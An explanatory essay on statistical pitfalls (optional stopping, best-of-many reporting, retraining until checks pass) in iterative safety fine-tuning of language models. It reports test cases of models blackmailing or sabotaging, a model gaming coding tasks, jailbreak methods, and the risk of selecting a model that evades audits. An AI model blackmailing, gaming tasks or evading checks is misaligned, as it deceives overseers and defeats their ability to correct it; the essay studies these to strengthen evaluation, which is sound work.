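# Optional stopping and forking paths in iterative safety fine-tuning

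## How a safety fine-tuning campaign works and what it claims

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. The developer supplies a smaller set of chosen examples, or a reward for certain answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the desired kind of answer more likely.

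Safety fine-tuning uses this method to reduce harmful behaviour, such as helping with a crime or deceiving the people a model works for. One pass of training is seldom enough, so developers work in rounds. They change the training data or settings, retrain, test a sample of the new model's behaviour, and repeat until the results look good. A campaign is a series of these rounds aimed at one safety goal, and each trained model it produces is a version.

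Campaigns often use the same test results to guide the fine-tuning and then as evidence that it succeeded. Statisticians described the problem with this in other sciences long before language models existed, and most of what they learned applies to fine-tuning too.

### One round

A round begins when a user reports a failure or the developer finds one by red teaming, which means attacking one's own model on purpose. The developer guesses at the cause and changes the training examples, the proportions in which they are mixed, or the behaviour that earns a reward. The developer then retrains the model and runs a spot check, a small test used to decide what to do next. The campaign stops if the result is good enough, and otherwise another round starts.

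*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Earlier tests had placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The team first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced transcripts in which the assistant reasoned more openly about its values while resisting, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger training set of the same kind brought it to about 1%. Anthropic's standard process for such problems is now to form a hypothesis about the cause, run experiments on it, try out fixes against a test kept separate from training, and apply the chosen fix to a large training run while watching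 for side effects.

Software can also run the loop, as in *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Three automated attack methods probe the current version with harmful requests, and the system keeps the exchanges in which an attack succeeded. It then does a short training run for each combination of attack source and training method, scores the resulting versions on a selection set (test cases used only to choose among versions), and gives the most promising combinations a full training run. A version passes the gate if its measured failure rate is even slightly lower than the current version's and it is not much worse than the original model at following instructions or answering harmless requests. The passing version with the largest measured gain becomes the starting point of the next round. Zheng and colleagues ran the system on four models. Each campaign accepted between one and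 three rounds and ended when no new candidate passed the gate.

*Safin-1.5* (2026) uses the same three-stage round and stresses that the system collects new successful attacks for every version, so it can catch weaknesses that an earlier update introduced. This is useful for training, but because the attacks change between rounds, the number of successful attacks in one round is a poor baseline for judging the next.

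### What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is the share of test cases on which a version misbehaves, according to a stated judge and with the cases drawn in a stated way. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Changing the judge or the source of the cases defines a different rate, even if the version stays the same.

How cases are chosen matters most when they come from a search for weaknesses. An adaptive attack system concentrates its attempts where attacks are already succeeding. *CART* (2026), which presents such a system, points out that the resulting failure count does not estimate how common failures are in deployment. The judge adds further uncertainty. When independent reviewers checked the findings in *CART*, they largely agreed on the yes-or-no verdicts, but the stated reasons and risk scores were less stable.

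One version of a model can therefore have several correct failure rates, depending on the test. After its campaign, the Qwen model that Zheng and colleagues trained failed on 0% of cases in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It failed on 4% in H-CoT, an attack that hijacks the model's written reasoning, and on 17% in X-Teaming, in which several agents work together to adapt an attack over a long conversation.

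### A running example

Suppose a version fails on 8% of the prompts in some large, well-defined population, though nobody knows this figure. The previous version also failed on 8%, so the latest round of training did not change the failure rate. The developer has set a pass mark of 5% and draws 200 prompts at random for a spot check, so the version passes if it fails on 10 or fewer.

The expected number of failures is 16, but the actual number varies with the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that model evaluations are experiments and that developers should analyse them as such, beginning with the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true value. For a share p measured on n independent cases, the binomial standard error is

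√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such spot checks would give a result within two standard errors of the truth, between about 4% and 12%. The pass mark lies inside that range.

The null hypothesis is the possibility that a test tries to rule out, in this case that training did nothing and the failure rate is still 8%. A false positive is a conclusion that the intervention worked when it did not. The false positive rate is the probability of reaching that conclusion when the null hypothesis is true. Here it is the probability that a version with a true failure rate of 8% fails on at most 10 of 200 prompts, which is 6.9% under the binomial distribution, or about one spot check in fourteen.

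Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. If training had halved the failure rate to 4%, the version would pass 82% of the time, so the power against that improvement is 82%. The developer would reject the improved version the other 18% of the time.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing (10 or fewer failures in 200) |
|---|---|
| 8% | 7% |
| 6% | 34% |
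| 5% | 58% |
| 4% | 82% |
| 2% | over 99% |

A confidence interval works in the other direction, from an observed result to the true rates that fit it. A 95% interval procedure produces ranges that contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. If the spot check finds 10 failures, an observed rate of 5%, Wilson's formula gives an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%. This formula is more accurate for small counts than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". The true rate of 8% is well inside the interval. A developer who reports only "5%" doesn't warn readers that the true rate could plausibly be higher.

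All of these figures assume 200 independent prompts and one answer to each. Real test sets often contain groups of near-identical prompts, and many tests sample several answers to the same prompt. Related cases carry less information than the same number of independent ones. A standard error that accounts for this grouping can be more than three times as large as one that ignores it, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test scores. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

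### Three things "it worked" can mean

Developers who say that a safety intervention worked may mean that the failure rate fell, that it is now below a stated bound, or that the improvement extends to situations nobody tested. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

To show that the rate fell, a developer has to compare two versions using the same source of prompts, the same judge and the same settings. Both scores are noisy, so the difference between them is noisier than either. In the running example, the difference between two separate spot checks has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A drop of three points or more, say from 8% to 5%, would turn up about 15% of the time with no change in the model. Under a rule that accepts any measured gain, like the safety condition in ReSI's gate, an unchanged version would beat its predecessor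 on fresh prompts about 46% of the time. Noise of this size cannot explain the largest improvements that Zheng and colleagues measured, such as their Ministral model going from failing on 85% of the cases in one jailbreak benchmark to failing on 2.6%. The acceptance rule matters more late in a campaign, when the remaining gains are small.

Attributing a fall in the failure rate to one change also requires a control, which is a version trained identically except for that change. Kutasov and colleagues ran such controls for their best dataset, which they built in six steps. When they left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the failure rate rose to 19%. When they left out an earlier step, the revision of the prompts, it rose only to 2%, a change they reported as within the error bars. The results are therefore strong evidence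 that the rewriting step helped but almost no evidence that revising the prompts did, although the failure rate rose in both cases, as expected.

A claim that the failure rate is below a bound does not require a comparison between versions. The Safin model in the ReSI experiments failed on 0.25% of HarmBench cases both before and after its campaign, so it met a bound of 1% on that sample without improving. The average X-Teaming failure rate across the four models fell from 86% to 31%, a very large improvement that still left it far above a bound of 5%. To support a claim about a bound, the whole plausible range for the true rate must lie below it. A pass mark of 5% does not ensure this, because a version whose true rate is exactly 5% passes more often than not, as the table shows. To support the claim "below 5%" with a false positive rate of at most 5%, a developer with 200 prompts would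 have to require 4 failures or fewer. Even a version that meets the bound, with a true rate of 4%, would pass that test less than one time in ten.

A confidence interval describes only the population that supplied the test cases, so even a larger sample from that population cannot establish that an improvement extends to other situations. The relevant evidence comes from tests that differ from the training data in ways that matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling their test suppressed the misbehaviour on that test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. They got the same improvement on the original test from a far smaller dataset in which users face ethical dilemmas and the model gives advice. The model trained on advice also did better in the audits, a difference the original test did not detect.

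Even so, a passed audit only adds one more situation to those tested. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored 0% on the blackmail-style tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result applies to their current tests and does not guarantee the same behavior in every possible situation.

### Four routes to a false claim

A single spot check, planned in advance and run once, would mislead the developer in the running example about 7% of the time. Campaigns rarely stay that simple, and four common habits make the error larger:

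- The developer tests the same version again and again and stops at the first pass.
- The developer trains many versions and reports the score of the best one, which probably owes part of its lead to luck.
- The developer settles on the prompts, the judge or the pass mark after seeing which choice makes the result look good.
- The developer trains on the failures that the test revealed and then uses the same test, or one much like it, to show that they are gone.

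Repeated testing and selection among versions both distort results because scores are noisy, so larger tests reduce the distortion. Training on the test, however, produces a real fall in the score, which more prompts of the same kind would only confirm more precisely.

Optional stopping means using the results to decide when to stop, without correcting for it. The mathematician Herbert Robbins devoted a section to the problem in a 1951 address, published the next year as *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952). He imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who wants an unwary statistician to reject a true null hypothesis, and who keeps sampling until the standard test comes out significant. He added that no intent to deceive is necessary, since "the two are often the same person". He wrote that the topic had received little attention in statistical theory, and pointed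 to only one earlier treatment, William Feller's 1940 article on the statistics of experiments in extrasensory perception.

"Forking paths" is a more recent term. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, took it from a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges about a labyrinth of branching futures. They were writing about psychology, where critics had accused researchers of "fishing" or "p-hacking", meaning running many analyses and publishing the one that worked. Gelman and Loken regretted those words because they suggest deliberate searching. A researcher may run just one analysis, choose it for sensible reasons, and still have a problem if different data would have led, just as sensibly, to a different analysis. The usual error calculation assumes that the analysis was chosen before the data were seen. A developer who looks at a batch of outputs and only then decides whether a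 half-refusal counts as a failure has the same problem, even if the developer counts failures only once.

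## Testing one model until it passes

Suppose the version in the running example narrowly misses the 5% pass mark and the developer suspects bad luck. Without retraining, the version's true failure rate stays at 8%. The developer can add prompts to the existing sample and recalculate the failure rate over all of them, or set the first result aside and repeat the whole check on fresh prompts. Both options give the version more chances to pass by luck, but repeating the check on fresh prompts usually raises the false positive rate much faster.

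### Adding prompts to a growing sample

Statisticians studied this case in clinical trials, where results arrive one patient at a time and doctors have an ethical reason to stop as soon as one treatment looks better. Peter Armitage, a British medical statistician, first worked on early stopping in wartime arms inspection. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013), he recalled that inspectors could test a few fuses from a batch, give a verdict if the result was clear, and test more if it was not. Stopping early saved effort, but the usual formulas for error rates apply to a single analysis, so they understate the risk of error when someone analyses the data repeatedly as results arrive.

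Those formulas usually concern p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A result is conventionally called "significant" if its p-value is below 5%, which gives a single planned test a false positive rate of 5%. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how this rate changes when an experimenter tests after every new observation and stops at the first significant result. McPherson's two-page note *Statistics* (1974) reported that ten such tests raise the rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Lowering the threshold for each test to 1.07% brings the overall rate back to 5%. That threshold is for ten evenly spaced tests, and other schedules need the more general corrections that sequential tests provide.

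The table shows the chance of at least one significant result when the null hypothesis is true and every test uses the 5% threshold. The two growing-sample columns come from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, and the last column assumes independent tests.

| Number of tests | Growing sample, normally distributed measurements | Growing sample, single yes-or-no outcomes | Fresh sample each time |
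|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 6% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% | 99% |

The yes-or-no figures are lower because the first few tests cannot reach significance. If the null hypothesis is a fair coin, five identical tosses still have a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the sixth test is the first that can be significant. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated this case 10,000 times for each setting and also found false positives in about 17% of runs by the fiftieth toss and 23% by the hundredth. Developers usually add prompts in batches, so their false positive rates are closer to those in the measurements column. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school experiment that checked the data 100 times, adding ten new pupils before each check, and found false positives in 37.6% of studies.

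The rate rises more slowly with a growing sample than with fresh samples because each test reuses all the earlier data. With batches of equal size, the correlation between the test statistics at looks i and j (i < j) is √(i/j). This is 0.71 between the first and second looks and 0.95 between the ninth and tenth, so a late look rarely changes the result.

Even so, the false positive rate keeps rising towards 100%. Robbins showed this with measurements that have a mean of zero and a variance of one under the null hypothesis. If Sₙ is the sum of the first n, the standard test rejects the null hypothesis when

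Sₙ > a√n,

where a is a constant that sets how strict the test is. A value of 3.09 gives a single test a false positive rate of one in a thousand. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random sums, the highest peaks of Sₙ/√n grow roughly like √(2 ln ln n). That quantity has no upper limit, so an experimenter who never stops sampling will eventually exceed any fixed a.

Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, the new test statistic has a correlation of only 0.1 with the old one, so the test is almost a fresh chance at a false positive. If the testing never stops, a false positive is certain. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), which is about choosing a model's settings after training, gives the same warning about p-values that an analyst recalculates as data arrive.

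Reaching certainty may take a very long time, however, because √(2 ln ln n) is still only about 2.3 at a million observations. For a developer, the rise to 19% within ten looks matters far more than the limit. Robbins suggested that a statistician who cannot insist on one sample size might agree on a smallest and a largest one, and he derived a bound on the false positive rate that depends on their ratio.

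Unlike in these calculations, the pass mark in the running example stays at 5%. A significance threshold moves closer to the null value of 8% as the sample grows, so chance results can still cross it. Suppose the developer fails the version on the first 200 prompts, adds another 200, and passes it if there are 20 or fewer failures in all 400. The total chance of a lucky pass rises only from 6.9% to 7.3%, because the larger sample tends to bring the measured rate closer to 8%. Looking early raises that chance much more. If the developer also looks after the first 20 prompts, the version passes with at most one failure, which happens 52% of the time.

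### Running the whole check again

A re-run on fresh prompts lets the developer forget the earlier failures. Let a be the probability that one check passes by luck. If the checks are independent, the probability that all K of them fail is (1 − a)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − a)ᴷ.

For a = 5% this gives 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty.

In the running example, where a is 6.9%, the chance of at least one pass would be 30% with five fresh checks, 51% with ten, and 76% with twenty. A developer who kept checking until the model passed would need between 14 and 15 checks on average.

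Ten checks use 2,000 prompts in total. Pooling their results would give an estimate of the failure rate with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points and leave little doubt that the rate was well above 5%. A developer who reports only the check that passed discards most of this data and publishes a worse estimate.

Many re-runs use the same prompts, in which case the formula gives an upper limit. If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt and the judge is consistent, a repeat changes nothing. If the model chooses its words partly at random, a repeat redraws those choices but keeps any luck in the selection of prompts. Reusing data also limits the error in other kinds of search but doesn't remove it. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), AI agents that tried analyses for ten rounds on the same data reported a nonexistent effect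 in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, instead of the expected 5%.

### Looking for mistakes only after a bad result

Developers can end up repeating a check until it passes, even though few would plan to. Many would look for a fault after a surprisingly bad score, and they could often find one, such as a server error, an ambiguous prompt or a judge that misreads refusals. They would then discard the result and run the check again, but they would accept a good score without looking for the same faults.

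This amounts to re-running the check after some of the failures. Let s be the probability that the search turns up a reason to discard a failed check. If the developer repeats the process until a result stands, the probability of ending with a pass is

a / (1 − (1 − a)s).

When a is 6.9%, this comes to 13% if the developer finds a fault in half of the failed checks, and 43% if the developer finds one in nine out of ten. The faults may all be real, but the error comes from looking for them only in failed checks. If the developer searched the passing checks just as hard and discarded them as readily, the figure would return to 6.9%.

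Rechecking only the answers marked as failures can also turn a failing result into a pass without a re-run. Suppose that 14 of the 200 answers are real failures, but the judge misses four of them and wrongly flags four harmless answers, so it still reports 14. The disappointed developer rereads those 14 and correctly strikes out the four false alarms, leaving 10, which is a pass. The new count is less accurate than the original because nobody reread the answers the judge had approved, which included the four missed failures.

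### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians think the decision to stop should not affect how anyone interprets the data. In a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials, Frank Anscombe wrote that "Sequential analysis is a hoax" and that experimenters should feel "entirely uninhibited" about changing their stopping rule midway. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, called it entirely appropriate for researchers to collect data until they have proved their point or run out of "time, money, or patience".

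Their argument comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. A Bayesian begins with a prior, a set of beliefs about the possible failure rates, and updates it according to how probable the observed data would be under each rate. For 10 failures in 200 prompts, the comparison between a rate of 4% and a rate of 8% is

(0.04/0.08)¹⁰ × (0.96/0.92)¹⁹⁰ ≈ 3.2.

The data are about three times as probable under 4%, which is modest support for an improvement. A stopping rule that depends only on the results so far multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Two developers who saw the same 200 answers should therefore draw the same conclusion, even if one had planned on 200 and the other stopped because the score looked good.

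Armitage disagreed at a 1959 meeting, whose proceedings were published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He said of an investigator who stops once the data depart far enough from the hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He asked Leonard Savage whether a determined experimenter could push a Bayesian to any conclusion too.

Savage answered with the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Each red ball drawn (and put back) multiplies the odds on "mostly red" by three, and each black ball divides them by three. To multiply the odds by more than ten, an experimenter must draw three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever doing so is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, even with unlimited draws. In general, the chance of ever multiplying the odds in favour of a false hypothesis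 by k or more is at most 1/k.

But for hypotheses that cover a range of values, this guarantee is an average over the prior. Savage conceded that if a true mean was very slightly below zero, a persistent experimenter was almost sure to convince a Bayesian that it was above zero. He argued in defence that the Bayesian had begun by thinking a value so close to zero very unlikely. George Barnard, from whom Savage had learned the principle in 1952, now limited it to choices between fully specified hypotheses. He thought the stopping rule did matter when someone tests a single hypothesis with no stated alternative.

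Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, argued that an experimenter who tries again and again has done something different from one who tries once, and has a different chance of error. She was answering a common objection to taking the stopping rule into account, which is that the rule exists only in the experimenter's head. Her example was one that Berger and Wolpert, two defenders of the Bayesian view, had accepted. An experimenter who samples until a 95% interval excludes zero will eventually succeed even if zero is the true value. A Bayesian with a flat prior, which gives zero no special weight, will then put 95% probability on an interval that excludes the true value. Berger and Wolpert considered this misleading only to frequentists, who judge a method by how often it errs over repeated use.

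How far the Bayesian guarantee holds in practice depends on whether analysts believe their priors. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, simulated a standard Bayesian test that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true, even with optional stopping. When they instead fixed the effect at one plausible value, the stated odds were slightly wrong with a fixed sample size. With optional stopping, the odds were much further off, and they were too high on average when sampling stopped early.

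Most analysts choose a default prior for convenience. For a failure rate, one common default is Jeffreys' prior, which gives a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times the probability of a rate between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used this prior for testing whether they would accept a bet that was favourable under it, and most refused. Rates near zero may be plausible for a safety-trained model, but the prior gives rates near 100% just as much weight. Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, so an analyst who uses it can hardly claim that the rule is irrelevant.

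Some Bayesian tests also limit false positives, as frequentists require. If the null hypothesis is a single value, such as a failure rate of exactly 8%, a developer can choose to reject it only if the data are at least 20 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The probability under the alternative is averaged over a prior fixed in advance. This rule keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, whenever the developer stops testing. A result of 10 failures in 200 has a ratio of 3.2, far below the threshold. The guarantee can fail when the null hypothesis covers many values, as when a developer tests whether two versions share the same unknown failure rate.

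This does not excuse a developer who hides failed checks, since the Bayesian argument applies to all the data. Suppose nine checks found 16 failures each and the tenth found 10. Together, these results are more than a trillion times as probable at a failure rate of 8% as at 4%. A reader who learns only that the version passed must consider how the developer decided what to report. A pass on a single planned check is about 12 times as probable at 4% as at 8%. But if the developer would have announced a pass on any of ten checks, the announcement is only about twice as probable at 4% as at 8%.

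*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies the Bayesian principle to language models, mainly to decide when a score is precise enough. The method assumes that the test items come from a well-defined population, the model behaves consistently during the test, and earlier answers do not affect which items come next. The order of the items also matters, because a developer who stops early on a test set arranged by topic has measured only the topics that came first. Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle the items but does not do so by default.

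## Retraining until a version passes and reporting the best one

After a failed spot check, most developers change something and retrain. The next check measures a new version, so a better result may reflect a real improvement as well as luck.

### The best of several equal versions

Suppose a developer trains ten versions on slightly different data, but the changes have no effect and every version fails on 8% of prompts. The developer tests each version on its own random sample of 200 prompts, so each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The developer then reports the lowest of the ten rates, which is the one with the most favourable sampling error.

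If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of K measured rates is too low by an expected

σ × e(K),

where e(K) is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest draw is below x only if all K draws are, which has probability Φ(x)ᴷ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw is below x. Averaging over that distribution gives e(K):

| Number of versions, K | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
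|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error of the best score, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.65 |

The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winning version's true performance, an effect called the winner's curse. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions K, since the expected maximum of K standard normal draws is never more than √(2 ln K), but much of it is already present after the first few versions.

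In the example, the best of ten versions would show about 5.1% (8 − 1.54 × 1.9), or 5.2% by the exact binomial calculation. The chance that at least one version meets the 5% pass mark is 51%, the same as for ten fresh checks of a single model. With 150 versions, roughly the number of methods in an AI-run search described later, the best would show 3.4% on average.

Developers more often give every version the same prompts. An unusually easy set then lowers all the scores together, and only the remaining error differs between versions. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, the expected error of the best score falls to σ × e(K) × √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten would score 5.9%, still two points too low.

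Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated choosing the best-scoring of several candidates that all had a true accuracy of about 60%, tested on 500 shared questions. The best score was too high by 1.5 points with three candidates, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with fifty. When they compared two equally good systems by their best scores, the one with fifty candidates scored higher than the one with three in 94% of trials.

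Ordinary error bars do not show the bias that comes from reporting the best score. In a related simulation, Zhang and colleagues put a standard 95% confidence interval around the best of fifty scores, and it contained the true value only 49% of the time. Whenever it missed, the whole interval was above the true value. The intervals were wide enough, but they were centred on a score inflated by chance.

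### Separating real differences from luck

Versions usually do differ somewhat. Let their true failure rates have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and let σ be the standard error of each measurement, as before. The measured rates then have a variance of τ² + σ², of which only τ² comes from real differences. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of the true rate of a version with measured rate x is

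μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − μ).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. Half of a version's lead over the average is real if τ equals σ, and none of it is real if τ is zero.

The same formula shows how much a developer gains by choosing the version with the best score. The expected true improvement over an average version is

e(K) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²).

The table applies this to the best of ten versions with an average failure rate of 8%.

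| Standard deviation of true rates | Best score, 200 prompts each | Winner's true rate | Best score, 2,000 prompts each | Winner's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| 1 point | 4.7% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 2 points | 3.7% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Larger tests reduce the exaggeration and also improve the choice of version. Choosing the version with the best score is reasonable in every row, since at worst it is no better than choosing at random. The mistake is to report the score used to choose the winner as its failure rate.

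To use the formula, a developer has to estimate τ², usually by subtracting σ² from the observed variance of the scores. Suppose ten versions average 8%, their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best scored 4.5%. Then τ² is about 6.25 − 3.7, or 2.6, and the best version keeps 41% of its lead over the average, for an estimated true rate of 6.6%. But ten versions give only a very rough estimate of τ². Even if the versions had no real differences, the observed variance would fall between 0.3 and 2.1 times σ² in 95% of campaigns.

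Shrinkage also assumes that the versions resemble one another. In the campaign that Kutasov and colleagues described, a new kind of transcript cut misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%, and it would make little sense to shrink that result towards the average of the earlier failures. If the developer instead chooses a version using one set of prompts and measures it on another, the second score has no winner's curse, however much the versions differ.

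### Variation between training runs

Two versions can differ even if the developer changes nothing on purpose, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) measured how much the seed matters.

The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets that contained nothing about safety. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the questions in each dataset. They ran each of these six combinations with five seeds for five epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each epoch. They then tested all 150 checkpoints on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and used an automated judge to determine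 the share that each checkpoint fulfilled.

Fine-tuning on the original datasets made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the amount varied. The largest gap was for a Llama model trained for four epochs, whose five versions fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. If the versions had been equally harmful and each tested on different prompts, their scores would have spanned about 4.6 points on average. They were tested on the same prompts, which should narrow the range further, so at least part of the nine-point gap probably reflects real differences between the versions. But because this gap is the largest of many, it is also subject to the winner's curse.

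Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each, with some randomness in word choice. Scores varied more after fine-tuning than before, enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on luck. On average, the Llama versions were more harmful when word choice was more random, but a team that trained only one version might have concluded the opposite. The models were small and the training eroded safety instead of building it, so these effects may differ in size in a large developer's safety fine-tuning.

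Whether this variation matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know how often one particular version fails can ignore it and test that version thoroughly. A claim that a type of training data makes models safer is about all the versions that such data would produce. If the developer trains m versions with the new data and m without it, and tests each on its own prompts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

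√(2(τ² + σ²)/m).

Here τ is the standard deviation between training runs. More prompts reduce σ but leave τ unchanged. If τ is 2 points, a comparison of two versions has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, even with unlimited prompts. Five versions on each side, with only 200 prompts per version, reduce the standard error to 1.8 points.

### Retraining until the checks pass

Some developers stop at the first version that passes instead of comparing many. *Putting up Bumpers*, which presents an Anthropic researcher's personal view, proposes an alignment strategy of this kind for the first AI systems with roughly human-expert abilities.

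The developer fine-tunes a model and audits it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings and attacking it with prompts. If an audit finds signs of misalignment (unintended goals or behaviour), the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary and tries again. The cycle ends when the model "appears, as best we can tell, to be well aligned", or when the same kind of failure recurs so often that the developer needs a new plan. Monitoring continues after release and can restart the cycle. In the researcher's early example, Claude 3.7, the team found by testing partly trained versions that the model was gaming its coding tasks, and partly corrected this by adjusting the fine-tuning.

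The strategy depends on the hypothesis that the cycle will end after a fairly small number of rounds and that the resulting model is then very likely to be aligned. The second part does not follow from the first. Let q be the share of retrained versions that are bad, b the share of bad versions that the checks miss, and f the share of good versions that they wrongly reject. If the versions are independent, the probability that a passing version is bad is

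qb / [qb + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

The table uses checks that miss 10% of bad versions and wrongly reject 5% of good ones.

| Share of versions that are bad | Chance that a passing version is bad | Average number of versions until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 91% | 9.2 |

If good versions are rare, a check that catches nine out of ten bad versions can still pass as many bad versions as good ones. The result is similar in the running example, where the spot check passes 7% of versions with an 8% failure rate and 82% of versions with a 4% failure rate. If nine in ten versions have the 8% failure rate, so do 43% of the versions that pass.

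Retrying does not change the middle column, because the first version to pass is a random draw from all the versions that would pass. A pass late in a campaign is therefore no stronger evidence than a pass on the first try. But retrying does ensure that the campaign ends with a pass. When 90% of versions are bad, the chance of ending with a bad version that passed is 9% for a developer who trains one version and gives up if it fails, and 49% for one who keeps retraining until a version passes. The chance of ending with a good version also rises, from under 10% to 51%.

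A pass after several failures may mean less than a pass on the first try, because nobody knows q, the share of versions that are bad, in advance, and a string of failures is evidence that it is high. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of versions are bad. If the first version passes, the chance that it is bad is 20%. If five fail and the sixth passes, the chance is 42%. This is a reason to report how many versions a campaign tried. Anthropic's essay similarly warns that if a model gets through only after many rounds, developers should worry that they have selected one that evades the checks. The researcher adds that the size of the problem depends on how likely one thought misalignment was beforehand, which q represents in the formula.

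The calculation ignores what developers learn from each failure. Under the proposal, developers are supposed to find and address the cause of each failure, which should make later versions better. If their changes reduce q from 90% to 50%, the chance that a passing version is bad falls from 49% to 10%. But if the changes never address the underlying fault, every version is bad, including the one that finally passes. Training aimed at the checks can also increase b from round to round, a problem discussed later.

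The researcher's main protection is many different checks. With excellent versions of all the proposed checks, the cycle could plausibly run thousands of times without weakening them much, but with only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds might lead to failure. Independence between the checks is crucial. Suppose a developer has six checks, each of which catches half of the bad versions and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, only 1.6% of bad versions pass all six, and when 90% of versions are bad (q = 90%), the chance that a passing version is bad is 16%. If 5% of bad versions have a fault that none of the six can detect, that chance rises to 44%. The essay recommends adding new checks late in the process as the number of rounds grows.

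### When "no significant difference" counts as a pass

How a developer defines a pass can make bad versions more likely to get through. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. A judge model then scored 720 sentence completions from each version from 0 to 10, with 10 being fully aligned. Only two models were significantly worse after the insecure training with both seeds used, and three more were worse with one seed.

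Schreiber and Goldstein proposed avoiding the problem by stopping training early. They worked backwards through each run's checkpoints and chose the latest one at which the insecure version was not significantly worse than the secure one (p ≥ 0.05). They called this the safe checkpoint. In the seven runs that had ended in misalignment, the safe checkpoints retained an average of 93% of the coding behaviour the training was meant to teach.

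A non-significant difference may be small, or large but poorly measured. At the end of training, one run of the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.34 points worse after insecure training, but counted as unaffected because the p-value was 0.205. A run of Qwen3-235B scored only 1.02 points worse, but counted as misaligned because the p-value was below 0.001. The DeepSeek p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 3.4 points. The upper end is above the 3.06 points by which the standard DeepSeek-V3.1 worsened in one of the clearest cases of misalignment.

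If the search stops at the first checkpoint that shows no significant deterioration, a less precise test is more likely to pass a checkpoint as safe, and each checkpoint tested is another chance to miss a real deterioration. If the test has 80% power and the last four checkpoints are all misaligned, the probability that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, assuming the results are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the search will still favour checkpoints that passed by luck.

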